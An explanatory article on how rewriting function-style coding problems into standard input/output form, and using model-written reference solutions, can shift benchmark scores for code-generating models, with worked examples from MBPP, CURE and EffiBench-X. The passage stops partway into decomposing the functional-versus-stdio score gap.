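# How format conversion and self-generated ground truth can distort evaluations of code-generating models

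## How generated programs are graded

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming problems with a grader, which is software that runs the program a language model writes for each problem and checks whether it works. The score is the share of problems solved, and researchers use these scores to compare models. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks and found 235 devoted to code generation, more than to any other task. They also found that 46% had gone through no quality check, and that 85% had no measures to make their verdicts reliable, such as checking that the tests exercise most of the code.

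Problems often go through preparation before a model sees them. Format conversion rewrites a problem and its tests to change how the program receives its input and delivers its answer. Self-generated ground truth means that a language model, not a person, wrote the program or the outputs that the grader treats as correct. Either step can change a model's score without changing the model. Such a change is an evaluation artefact, meaning that it comes from how the test was built or run and not from the model's ability.

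Earlier work mostly scored generated code by its similarity to a known correct answer, without running it. One such score was BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures overlap in word sequences. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that a problem has a huge number of correct programs, which need not look alike. When they plotted BLEU scores for correct and incorrect programs on four problems, the two groups overlapped heavily. They argued for grading by functional correctness, which counts a program as correct if it passes a set of test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give.

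### One problem in two formats

One beginner's exercise in MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is to decide whether a number is non-prime. MBPP is a set of 974 short Python tasks that Austin, Odena and colleagues collected from crowdworkers for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) prints two versions of the exercise side by side.

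The original is in the functional format: the model writes a function, and the grader calls it with arguments and compares the returned value. The prompt describes the task and gives the function's first line, `def is_not_prime(n):`. The tests are assertions, lines of Python that raise an error if what they state is false:

```python
assert is_not_prime(2) == False
assert is_not_prime(10) == True
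```

A model might complete the function like this:

```python
def is_not_prime(n):
    return any(n % d == 0 for d in range(2, n))
```

The grader loads the function and runs the assertions. For 2, the function has no divisors to try, so it correctly returns `False`. For 10, it finds the divisor 2 and returns `True`. Both assertions hold, so the program passes.

The rewritten version is in the stdio format, short for standard input and output: the model writes a whole program that reads text from standard input and prints text to standard output. The prompt now asks for a program that takes an integer of at least 2 and prints `True` if it is non-prime and `False` otherwise. The function name has gone, and the test cases are plain text:

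| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 2 | False |
| 10 | True |

The same algorithm needs a line to read the number and a call to print the result:

```python
n = int(input())
print(any(n % d == 0 for d in range(2, n)))
```

The grader runs this program once per test, feeds it the input and compares what it prints with the stored output, and the program passes again.

The comparator is the part of the grader that decides whether two outputs are equal. The functional version compares values with Python's `==`, while the stdio version compares text, and the two can disagree. Suppose the model's code produces 0 and 1 instead of `False` and `True`. Python treats 0 as equal to `False` and 1 as equal to `True`, so the function passes both assertions. The stdio program prints the character 0, which the comparator rejects if the expected text is "False". The rejection is fair here because the prompt specified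 which words to print. If it had not, the grader would have failed a program whose arithmetic was correct.

If a problem has several right answers, a comparator that stores only one answer per input will mark the others wrong. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) excludes such problems for this reason.

### From a run to a verdict

The Agnostics grader, for example, extracts the program from the model's reply, compiles it if the language needs compiling, and runs it on each test input inside a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Compilation and each run have time limits, and the grader kills any program that overflows a 5 MB output buffer. A program fails if there is a single timeout or if any of its outputs differs from the expected output.

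Time limits are part of the test and differ between benchmarks. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026), a version of LiveCodeBench for twelve programming languages, allows six seconds per test. Chen and colleagues allowed three when they ran their model Codex on APPS, a collection of coding-competition problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.70% of the interview-level problems. They also reported a score of 7.94%, which counts programs that ran out of time on some tests but failed none outright.

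Graders make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong program that passes every test. The function below checks for even numbers above 2, which is a different property from being non-prime:

```python
def is_not_prime(n):
    return n > 2 and n % 2 == 0
```

It gives the right answers for 2 and 10, so it passes both assertions, but it is wrong about 9. More tests make it less likely that a wrong program passes. MBPP has three tests per problem, Chen and colleagues' HumanEval has 7.7 on average, and version 2 of LiveCodeBench has about 17.

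A false negative is a correct program that the grader rejects. Either an incorrect expected output or a vague problem statement can cause one. While collecting training problems, Chen and colleagues found that some prompts described the function in too little detail, so the tests could penalise a valid solution. They had Codex write 100 programs per problem and dropped the problem if none passed. This removes many bad problems, but it also removes sound ones that were too hard for Codex, and the filter cannot distinguish the two.

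### What pass@1 measures

Most of the headline figures are pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single sampled program. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one attempt per problem gives a noisy number. Researchers therefore sample several programs and average. The general measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and estimate

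$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. With k = 1 it is (n − c)/n, so pass@1 for a problem is just c/n. If three of ten programs pass, the problem contributes 0.3. Jain and colleagues sample ten programs per problem, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues twenty.

Averaging over attempts reduces the effect of luck in sampling but doesn't correct for a faulty test, which fails the same correct program every time. Because a program has to pass all of a problem's tests, a small error rate in the tests can cause a larger error in the score. For example, if 1% of expected outputs were wrong, the errors were independent, and each problem had 17 tests, about 16% of problems would contain at least one wrong output, and no correct program could pass them. Real errors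 probably cluster in a few badly prepared problems, so fewer problems would be affected.

### The two uses of a reference solution

A reference solution is a program that the grader or its builder treats as correct and uses to determine the right output. If the tests already come with trustworthy outputs, a new program can be graded without one. A reference solution is needed in two situations.

An evaluator may want more test inputs than the dataset supplies. LeetCode, a website of interview-style programming problems, keeps its full tests hidden, so Jain and colleagues had to make their own. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to write input generators, two that sample at random and four that target corner cases, and then checked the resulting inputs by running correct programs they had collected. Inputs made this way don't come with answers, so a reference solution is run on each one to get the expected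 output. The grader then compares that output with what each tested model's program produces.

The reference solution is also used to judge test cases that a model writes. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a method for training models to write tests as well as programs. It reports unit test accuracy, the share of model-written test cases whose stated output matches the reference solution's output. If a model proposes the input 9 with the output `True` for the exercise above, the test case counts as accurate if the reference solution also gives `True` for 9.

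The even-number function passed both available tests, so a check that uses only those tests would accept it as the reference. Because the function returns `False` for 9, grading against it would mark the model's correct test as an error and approve the incorrect test that expects `False`.

### Where the formats come from

In HumanEval and MBPP, the solution to each problem is a function. Each of HumanEval's 164 hand-written problems has a function signature, a short description, a solution and tests. For MBPP, Austin and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write a problem statement, a function that solves it and three assertions, and told them not to print to the console. They also used a program to check that every reference solution passed its tests. LeetCode solutions are functions too, and the starter code already names the function.

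Programming contests, such as those on the websites AtCoder and Codeforces, usually have entrants instead submit complete programs that read and print text. CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems, keeps that format, and so do most of the test problems in APPS.

LiveCodeBench mixes the formats because it draws on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It adds new problems over time so that researchers can test a model on ones published after its training data ends. Version 2 had 511 problems, 235 of them from LeetCode. Version 5 has 880. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues count 381 with Python starter code and 499 that use stdio, so converting all of version 5 to stdio means rewriting 43% of its problems.

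### Why researchers convert problems and generate references

A benchmark that mixes functional and stdio problems needs two sets of instructions for the model and two ways of running its answers. Converting every problem to stdio means only one of each is needed. Wang and colleagues, who test on five datasets, converted all of MBPP and the functional problems in LiveCodeBench and LiveBench, another regularly updated benchmark, for "consistency and ease of evaluation".

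The stronger reason for testing programs through text input and output is that the same tests work in any programming language. An assertion in Python can only test Python. Ivanova and colleagues give the example `assert binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10`, which takes several lines of test code in Java and must be rewritten for every further language. As text, the input is "5 2" and the output is "10", which a program in any language can read and print. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues estimate that MultiPL-E, a benchmark that carries HumanEval's function tests into other languages, needs a translator of about 500 lines for each language. Their own stdio system needs a configuration file of four or five lines. However, text carries less information than typed values, and a model can now fail because its program parses the input or formats the output incorrectly. Ivanova and colleagues list this among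 the limitations of their benchmark.

Researchers generate reference solutions because many datasets come with tests but no solution. Wang and colleagues took reference code from CodeContests and MBPP, but for their other three datasets they used programs written by a language model that passed all the supplied tests. They describe collecting ground-truth code as costly and labour-intensive, which is plausible because somebody has to solve each problem, and contest problems are hard. A model can attempt hundreds of problems overnight, and researchers can screen its solutions with the existing tests.

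### Which number, and in which direction

Neither practice is a mistake in itself. What matters in any given case is which reported number the step could change, and whether it would push that number up or down. The main possibilities are these:

| What goes wrong | Number at risk | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion makes the input harder to read, or the answer easier to misprint | pass@1 | Down |
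| Conversion spells out something the original left vague | pass@1 | Up |
| A faulty reference supplies the expected outputs | pass@1 | Down for correct programs, up for programs with the same fault |
| A faulty reference judges model-written tests | Unit test accuracy | Down for correct tests, up for tests with the same mistake |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. A reference used only to check model-written tests cannot affect pass@1 if the tests used to grade the programs came with the dataset.

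If format conversion lowered a model's pass@1 by five points on the 381 functional problems in LiveCodeBench version 5, its score on all 880 problems would fall by about 2.2 points. Other changes to how problems are prepared can have a much larger effect. Austin and colleagues edited part of MBPP by hand to fix ambiguous descriptions, odd function signatures and tests that did not match the text. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the same model solved 63% before the edits and 79% after. These edits repaired the problems rather than converting them, so the 16-point difference does not estimate the effect of conversion.

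A shift in scores can change the ranking of models only if it affects some models more than others, because they handle text input badly or happen to share the reference's mistakes.

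## CURE: turning function tests into lines of text

CURE trains one language model to write both programs and the unit tests that check them, so the model can check its own work. Wang and colleagues have it write 16 programs and 16 tests for a problem, then keep the program that passes the most tests. Earlier training methods used correct solutions to teach models to write tests, while CURE needs only problems that come with some test cases.

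Wang and colleagues trained on about 4,500 of the easier CodeContests problems, which are already in stdio format. They converted problems only for evaluation, rewriting all of one of their five benchmarks and parts of two others. The conversion therefore cannot have affected training, but it can affect pass@1 on those three benchmarks.

### How the training works

In each training step, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem. The training software runs every program on the new tests and on the tests supplied with the problem. A program earns one point for each supplied test it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.

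If all the correct programs pass a new test, the reward for that test is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass. Suppose 4 of the 16 programs are correct. If all 4 pass and 9 of the 12 wrong programs fail, the reward is 9. If one of the 4 fails and 5 wrong programs pass, the reward is −5. If every program passes, the reward is 0, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests.

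Wang and colleagues derived this reward from the quantity

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

where p_u is the chance that a generated test is correct, p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. They proved that if μ is positive, a correct program passes more of m generated tests than a wrong program does with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). The guarantee is weak for small m (with μ = 0.5 and 16 tests it is only 39%), but it approaches certainty as m grows.

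The proof assumes that a correct program always passes a correct test. This can fail when a program with the right algorithm misreads its input or prints its answer in the wrong format. Contest problems usually limit this risk by describing the input layout in detail, but a problem originally written as a function test has no such description unless someone adds one.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7 and 14 billion parameters. The trained versions are called ReasonFlux-Coder. Training raised the share of problems solved by a single program by an average of 5.3 percentage points across both sizes and all five benchmarks.

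### The conversion rule

Two of the five benchmarks, CodeContests and a sample of 500 Codeforces problems, needed no conversion. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench version 2 mix the two formats, and 46% of the LiveCodeBench problems are functional. All MBPP problems are functional, and its standard test set has 500 problems according to its Hugging Face listing, *Mostly Basic Python Problems*.

The conversion rule puts each variable on its own line and writes a list as its values on a single line, separated by spaces. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with this assertion:

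```python
assert work("a", [1, 2, 3]) == 2
```

The converted test has this input, and its expected output is `2`:

```text
a
1 2 3
```

Nothing goes wrong in this example. A program that expects a string and then a list of integers can recover both arguments exactly.

However, the prompt for writing programs does not include the rule. It contains only the problem, an instruction to think first, and an instruction to use `input()` and `print()`, so the model has to work out the layout from the problem's wording or any examples in it.

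### What the rule loses

A conversion loses information if two different sets of arguments turn into the same text. Sometimes a type signature, which declares the type of each argument, is enough to tell them apart. If the signature specifies an integer, the text `5` means the number 5 and not the string "5". Other collisions remain even when every type is known. The table shows the rule applied literally, so nested lists are also flattened onto one line.

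| Different arguments | Shared text | Does a type signature settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| `5` and `"5"` | `5` | Yes |
| `7` and `[7]` | `7` | Yes |
| `[]` and `""` | A blank line | Yes, if the blank line survives |
| `[]` and `[[]]`, both as lists of lists | A blank line | No |
| `[[1, 2], [3]]` and `[[1], [2, 3]]` | `1 2 3` | No |
| `["New York"]` and `["New", "York"]` | `New York` | No |
| `"a\nb", "c"` and `"a", "b\nc"` | Three lines: `a`, `b`, `c` | No |

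Converting ragged lists, whose rows differ in length, can make a task impossible. Suppose a function returns the length of the longest row. The answer is 2 for `[[1, 2], [3]]` and 3 for `[[1, 2, 3]]`, but both arguments become `1 2 3`, so no program can pass both tests.

The paper's example has only a flat list. The converters may have put each row of a nested list on its own line, which would preserve rows of different lengths if the input had only one nested list. With two nested lists, the boundary between the arguments would be lost. For example, `[[1], [2]], [[3]]` and `[[1]], [[2], [3]]` would both become the lines 1, 2 and 3. Contest problems avoid this by giving the number of rows first.

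Empty lists cause more problems than the table shows. In Python, `input().split()` correctly turns a blank line into an empty list. But if the last argument is an empty list and the software that stores or loads the tests trims trailing blank lines, the final `input()` has nothing to read and the program crashes. A program that reads all the input at once and splits it on whitespace also loses the empty list's position.

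A string with spaces causes no trouble when it has its own line and the program reads the whole line. Inside a list, it becomes ambiguous because a space can either belong to a string or separate two items. A line break inside a string is worse, because it looks like the start of the next argument.

Much of the data would survive the conversion intact. Numbers, single words and flat lists of numbers can all be recovered if their types are known, and the non-prime exercise from MBPP takes a single integer. Wang and colleagues do not report how many problems contain the awkward values.

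The types are not always available. MBPP's listing on Hugging Face has fields for the description, the code and the tests, but none for argument types. A converter can infer them from the assertions, where `[1, 2, 3]`, for example, is a list of integers. The tested model can do so only if it sees the assertions or an example that makes the types clear.

A converter could lose less information and still produce text if it kept each argument on its own line but wrote it as a Python literal, with quotation marks around strings and brackets around lists. This would keep `["New York"]` distinct from `["New", "York"]` and would also preserve the differences between the ragged lists. However, programs would then have to parse Python or JSON notation, which contest programs rarely do.

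### From equal values to matching text

Conversion also changes what counts as the right answer. Consider a function that averages two numbers:

```python
def average(a, b):
    return (a + b) / 2
```

Python's division operator returns a floating-point number, so `average(1, 3)` is `2.0`. The assertion `average(1, 3) == 2` still holds because Python treats `2.0` and `2` as equal. As a stdio program, the same code prints `2.0`, which fails if the converted test has `2` as its expected output and the comparator compares text.

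Lists cause a more common problem. When a function returns `[1, 2]`, Python can compare the list directly with the expected value. A program that calls `print([1, 2])` outputs `[1, 2]`, but the conversion rule would make the expected output `1 2`. Sets are also difficult because Python ignores the order of their elements when comparing them but has to print them in some order.

Text comparison can also be more lenient. In Python, the string `"2"` doesn't equal the number `2`, and the tuple `(1, 2)` doesn't equal the list `[1, 2]`. But the string and the number look the same when printed, as do the tuple and the list if the program prints their elements with spaces between them. A function that fails its assertion because it returns the wrong type can therefore pass after conversion. This raises pass@1, whereas the other losses lower it, although returning the wrong type is probably a rarer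 mistake than printing an answer in the wrong form.

How much of this matters depends on the comparator, which Wang and colleagues do not describe. Many contest judges ignore spacing but still compare strings. For example, the checker on PEGWiki's *Judge:Help/check.cpp*, a help page for a programming-contest site, skips blank lines, splits each other line at spaces and compares the pieces as strings. It would accept `1  2` with two spaces for `1 2`, but reject `2.0` for `2`.

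Knowing the return type would fix the number problem, because the grader could read both outputs as numbers and compare their values, as the original assertion did. The grader still could not restore the row boundaries of a nested list if the expected output no longer contains them.

### A problem that still reads like a function

Three different converted problems appear in the paper as examples of what the trained models write tests for. In one of them the task is to divide an array into three contiguous pieces so that the sum of their first elements is as small as possible. The statement introduces "an array of integers nums of length n" and asks the solver to "Return" the minimum. Its example input is a single line:

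```text
1 2 3 12
```

The expected output is 6, from the pieces [1], [2] and [3, 12]. The first piece always begins with the first number, so the answer is that number plus the two smallest of the rest. A correct program is short:

```python
nums = list(map(int, input().split()))
print(nums[0] + sum(sorted(nums[1:])[:2]))
```

The word "return" is left over from the functional format. A model that took it literally would write a function and print nothing, but the prompt's instruction to use `print()` should prevent that. The letter n is a bigger problem. Contest problems usually give the size of a list before the list itself. The same appendix has an example, in a test that ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, a smaller model trained with CURE, wrote for a problem about choosing courses. The input begins `3 3 2`, where the second number is the number of courses, and one line for each course follows.

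A program that followed this convention on the array problem would start like this:

```python
n = int(input())
nums = list(map(int, input().split()))
```

The first line of the program tries to convert the whole text `1 2 3 12` into one integer, and Python raises an error. Another common style reads all the numbers at once and takes the first as n:

```python
data = list(map(int, open(0).read().split()))
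n = data[0]
nums = data[1:n + 1]
print(nums[0] + sum(sorted(nums[1:])[:2]))
```

This version runs without crashing, but it takes n to be 1, keeps a one-element list containing 2, and prints 2 instead of the correct answer, 6. Its last line uses the same formula as the correct program.

The model can avoid the error, because the example shows that the input doesn't start with a length. A program that expects one doesn't follow part of the problem. But the functional version never tested this, since the grader passed the function a finished list. The converted problem tests both whether the model can solve the array problem and whether it can infer the input layout from an example that conflicts with a common convention.

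The project's dataset card, the description that accompanies the download, adds to the confusion. It illustrates the stdio format with the sum of a list, where the input is `5` on one line and `1 2 3 4 5` on the next, so the length comes first. The example appears in both the older and the newer wording in nielsr's edit, *Improve dataset card with task category, tags, and improved formatting*. The older wording described this as the format that CodeContests and Codeforces use, so the example may have been meant only for contest problems. But the card contrasts it with a functional assertion about the same list, so a reader would reasonably expect converted lists to have a length line too, although the three converted problems in the paper have none.

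### What the formatting-error rates count

Wang and colleagues were aware that an untrained model might lose points for formatting and adjusted their prompts to reduce this. They report the errors that remained:

| Base model | Unit tests with formatting errors | Programs with formatting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 0.08% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1% | 0.05% |

They point out that these rates are much smaller than the gains from training. If the 0.08% rate for programs held on MBPP, it would amount to about 6 of the 8,000 programs that a model writes in 16 attempts at 500 problems. The 9% rate for unit tests is less negligible, but the average gain in unit test accuracy was 37.8 points.

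But this count treats a reply as a formatting error only if the software could not extract an answer from it, for instance because the model did not put its test under the required headings. The software can easily extract the program that tries to read n from `1 2 3 12`. That program then crashes, and the grader records it as wrong. A program that prints `2.0` for `2` or leaves the brackets on a list is also extracted and marked wrong. The formatting error rate would therefore still be 0.08% if one program in ten misread its input.

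The low rates therefore rule out one explanation for the gains, that the base models wrote good programs in replies the grader could not use. They don't show whether the programs read and printed text as the converted tests required. Measuring that would require sorting the failed programs by cause or running the same models on the original functions.

### The MBPP scores

MBPP should show the effect of conversion most clearly, because every problem in it was converted. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 66.3% of the converted problems with a single program and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves 76.3%. The Qwen team publishes its own MBPP scores for these models on the functional format, but the difference between the two sets of scores reflects several other changes as well as conversion.

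EvalScope's *MBPP*, the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, describes one common way to run the functional version. Comparing it with CURE's setup shows how much can differ:

| | Wang and colleagues | EvalScope |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A whole program | A Python function |
| Test cases in the prompt | Only if the converted problem includes examples | Yes |
| Solved examples before the task | None | Three by default |
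| Instruction to reason first | Yes | Not part of the standard task |
| Check | Printed output | Python assertions |

The test assertions in an MBPP prompt show the function's name, the order and types of its arguments, and the form of the answer. MBPP's descriptions are often a single sentence, which may have several reasonable readings without an example. A model that does worse on the converted version may do so because the prompt lacks this information, not because the model has difficulty with `input()`.

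Evaluations also differ in which MBPP problems they use. Some use the 500-problem test set and others use the hand-edited part, and the editing alone raised scores by 16 points in Austin and colleagues' comparison. Sampling settings, time limits and the number of attempts can differ too. Random variation between attempts is a minor concern for CURE, because its scores are averages over 16 runs and the standard errors for the MBPP gains are about 0.2 points.

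Qwen2.5-14B-Coder-Instruct, a version of the 14B model specialised for programming, solves 72.6% of the converted problems, 3.7 points less than the general model. Yet it leads the general model by 5.8 points on LiveBench and 4.7 on LiveCodeBench. It might be worse at inferring input layouts for short exercises, but it also trails on CodeContests, whose tests were not converted, so the gap could have other causes.

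A second paper gives a better idea of how far preparation can move an MBPP score. Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *ACE*, trained models to write programs and also inputs that make programs crash. They evaluated two of the same models as Wang and colleagues on three of the same benchmarks, with a prompt that also requires standard input and output:

| Model | Benchmark | Wang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
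|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MBPP | 66.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench v2 | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CodeContests | 21.2% | 23.2% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | MBPP | 70.2% | 29.5% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench v2 | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 25.9% | 26.4% |

The two evaluations' scores differ by no more than four points on LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, but by more than 40 on MBPP. The lower MBPP score is hard to believe as a measure of ability, since it would mean that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves beginners' exercises about as rarely as contest problems. Extra attempts help surprisingly little. With ten tries per MBPP problem, the model solves 39.8% in Huang and colleagues' evaluation, well below its one-try score in the other.

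That pattern suggests that many problems were close to impossible to pass, because the prompt lacked information, the tests had an unexpected layout or the comparator was too strict. In training, Huang and colleagues required the output to match the expected output exactly. They don't say where their MBPP data came from or how they converted it, so conversion is a plausible but unestablished cause of the gap. Both scores come from stdio prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between stdio and function formats. It shows that two groups can report nearly unrelated MBPP results for the same model even when both use standard input and output.

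### Whether training on contest problems gives a format advantage

The published results compare ReasonFlux-Coder with its base models on the same converted problems, so a fault that makes a problem impossible to pass lowers both scores and can't create a gain. But if a layout is merely hard to read, training might teach a model to cope with it, which could raise that model's score relative to its base.

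CURE's training gives a reason to expect some effect. It consists of hundreds of steps on contest problems, and a program earns points only if it reads the input correctly and prints the output in the right form. A base model that could already produce the right algorithm but sometimes mishandled the input or output would improve without learning any new algorithms. Avoiding such mistakes on about 4 more programs in 100 would account for the 7B model's entire 3.9-point gain on MBPP, and the published formatting-error rates do not rule out that explanation.

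If the advantage were specific to converted problems, the gains should be largest where conversion was most extensive. In the results of Wang and colleagues they are not:

| Benchmark | Converted problems | Gain, 7B | Gain, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | All | 3.9 points | 2.2 points |
| LiveBench | Some | 6.0 points | 11.1 points |
| LiveCodeBench v2 | 46% | 4.3 points | 7.0 points |
| CodeContests | None | 4.7 points | 6.5 points |
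| Codeforces | None | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |

MBPP has the smallest gain of any benchmark for the 14B model and the second smallest for the 7B model. However, it is also the easiest benchmark, so it leaves the least room for improvement. For the 7B model, training removed 12% of the base model's failures on MBPP and 6% on CodeContests. For the 14B model, it removed about 9% on each. This comparison gives little evidence that training helps more on converted problems, but it is too rough to rule that out.

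It also can't detect a general improvement at handling text input, which would raise scores on all five benchmarks. Handling text input is a legitimate part of contest problems, but on MBPP, which was designed to test short Python functions, a gain from that improvement would be an evaluation artefact.

Huang and colleagues also train on CodeContests, and their method rewards inputs on which some programs crash and others do not. In a sample of 100 such inputs, they classed about a quarter as format-sensitive, with irregular spacing or unusual but valid line structures. Programs that handle these inputs without crashing are more likely to enter the training data. Their 4B model gained 10.2 points on MBPP, from 25.6% to 35.8%, compared with 5.0 on CodeContests. They interpret the gains on MBPP and LiveCodeBench as evidence of robustness to unfamiliar problems. Some of the MBPP gain could equally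 come from practice at parsing text, particularly if a difficult layout kept the initial score so low.

Running the base and trained models on MBPP's original functions would separate these explanations, because the gain would shrink if part of it had come from reading and printing text. Neither group reports this test.

### The released data and its later use

Gen-Verse, the organisation that released CURE's code and models, has also published the converted MBPP problems as *MBPP*, a single 283 kB file small enough for one person to read through. The paper does not specify how nested lists are handled, but this must be visible in the problems that take a matrix or a list of tuples.

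The paper also leaves a gap in its account of the reference solutions. Wang and colleagues state that they used MBPP's own code directly to judge the tests that models write. But that code consists of functions. A file that only defines `is_not_prime` reads nothing and prints nothing, so its output would not match any test that expects a non-empty output. Every model's reported unit test accuracy on MBPP is far above zero, so somebody must have added code to parse the input, call the function and print the result.

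That added code has to settle all the choices discussed above, including whether `5` is a number or a string, where one row ends and the next begins, and whether to print a list with brackets. If the tested model has no way to infer one of these choices, the evaluation will count reasonable tests as wrong. This would lower unit test accuracy without changing pass@1.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later used CURE's benchmarks in *CoSPlay* to test a method that improves programs and tests together without further training. They left out MBPP and kept the other four, including the two with some converted problems. They report 239 problems from CodeContests and 467 from Codeforces, while Wang and colleagues report 200 and 500 in the CURE paper. Either the released files differ from the CURE paper's description or Hu and colleagues changed the selection.

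Hu and colleagues' scores for single programs are nevertheless close to the originals. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report 33.1% on LiveBench and 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 31.1% and 26.9% in the CURE paper. For ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, the scores agree to within 0.3 points on both benchmarks. This is good evidence that the original scores are reproducible, but not that the conversion was sound, since a badly converted problem would fail the same programs both times.

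*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combined the weights of the CURE model with those of two others, one trained to use software tools and one to handle long texts. It measured coding ability on LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, using CURE's conversion from functions to lines of text. Of the three original models, only the CURE model had practised on contest-style input. If the converted layouts are hard to read, a merged model that lost some of the benefit of that practice would appear to have lost coding ability.

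## EffiBench-X: the score gap between function and standard-input problems

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues ran the same model in both formats, so their results don't show how much a change of format lowers a model's score. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show this, because it reports results for the two formats separately. It tested 26 models on 623 competition problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. Every model solved a larger share of the functional problems than of the stdio problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@1 of 85.60% on functional problems and 57.60% on stdio problems.

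The functional and stdio scores compare different problems as well as different formats. All 338 functional problems come from LeetCode, and all 285 stdio problems come from other websites: 149 from AtCoder, 93 from CodeChef, 33 from Aizu and 10 from Codeforces. If format caused the whole 28-point gap, it would be one of the largest influences on a coding score, but the difference in problems could also contribute.

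### How the benchmark runs a program

EffiBench-X mainly measures efficiency. For each problem, Qing and colleagues collected solutions by human experts and used the fastest as the baseline for running time. If the human solution takes time $T^H$ and the model's program takes $T^L$, the model's score for that problem is

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{T^H}{T^L}\right)$$

A program that fails any test scores 0. Two memory scores work the same way, one for peak memory and one for the area under the curve of memory use over time. Each model wrote one program per problem and language, and each run had a limit of 10 seconds.

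The functional problems also send text through standard input, but a template written by a language model converts it to typed values, calls the tested model's function and prints the result. In a stdio problem, the tested model must itself write the code that parses the input and prints the result.

The comparator is a separate evaluation function for each problem. It parses both outputs and compares their meaning rather than their exact text, so it can accept a list in a different order if the problem allows one. Many printing errors that could lose models points on CURE's converted problems should therefore not count against them here. If format explains the gap, most of the errors behind it should be in how the programs read input.

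### The gap and the explanation for it

The size of the gap varies widely between models:

| Model | Functional pass@1 | Stdio pass@1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 76.53% | 47.60% | 28.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 92.50% | 63.92% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.60% | 57.60% | 28.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 55.13% | 33.51% | 21.6 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 64.89% | 45.96% | 18.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 43.15% | 34.68% | 8.5 |
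| GPT-4o | 45.02% | 41.93% | 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.12% | 35.20% | 2.9 |

The gap between functional and stdio scores averages about 16 points across all 26 models. The top models rank in mostly the same order on both groups of problems, but GPT-4o trails Claude-3.5-Haiku by 10 points on functional problems and leads it by 8 on stdio problems. This reversal is an exception to Qing and colleagues' claim that the ranking of models stays consistent between the two groups.

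Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus has a small gap because the grader could find no code in 52% of its replies, which lowers its score in both formats. This happened in only 0.16% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and 0.05% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's, so it cannot explain their large gaps.

Qing and colleagues attribute the gap to input and output. They think models struggle more with parsing input, managing buffers and optimising these operations than with the core algorithm. A buffer is memory that holds data on its way in or out. A program that reads a large input in small pieces can be much slower than one that reads it in bulk.

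Their efficiency results give this explanation only patchy support. The time scores do fall sharply on stdio problems, from 74.53% to 45.68% for DeepSeek-R1, but a failed program counts as 0, so most of that fall reflects wrong programs and not slow ones. Dividing the time score by pass@1 gives the average score of the programs that passed:

| Model | Passing functional programs | Passing stdio programs |
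|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 88% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 59% |

If models generally handled buffers badly, their passing stdio programs should be slower relative to the human ones. This is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of the other three models. Qing and colleagues also sorted the causes of inefficient code for three models. Input and output overhead accounted for 5.3% of cases for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 11.4% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 17.5% for GPT-4o, while poor choice of algorithm accounted for at least 28% for each model. GPT-4o has the largest share of input and output overhead but by far the smallest format gap of the three.

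Slow reading could still lower pass@1 by pushing programs past the time limit. But when Qing and colleagues cut the limit from 10 seconds to 5, the time scores of six models fell by at most 0.07 points. Very few passing programs can have needed between 5 and 10 seconds, so probably few others narrowly missed the 10-second limit.

That leaves parsing errors, which would make a program crash or give a wrong answer. The paper does not count them.

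### Format and website change together

Let F stand for a model's pass@1 in functional format and S for its pass@1 in stdio format. Let L mean the LeetCode problems and C the problems from the four other sites. The published gap then splits into two parts:

$$F_L - S_C = (F_L - F_C) + (F_C - S_C)$$

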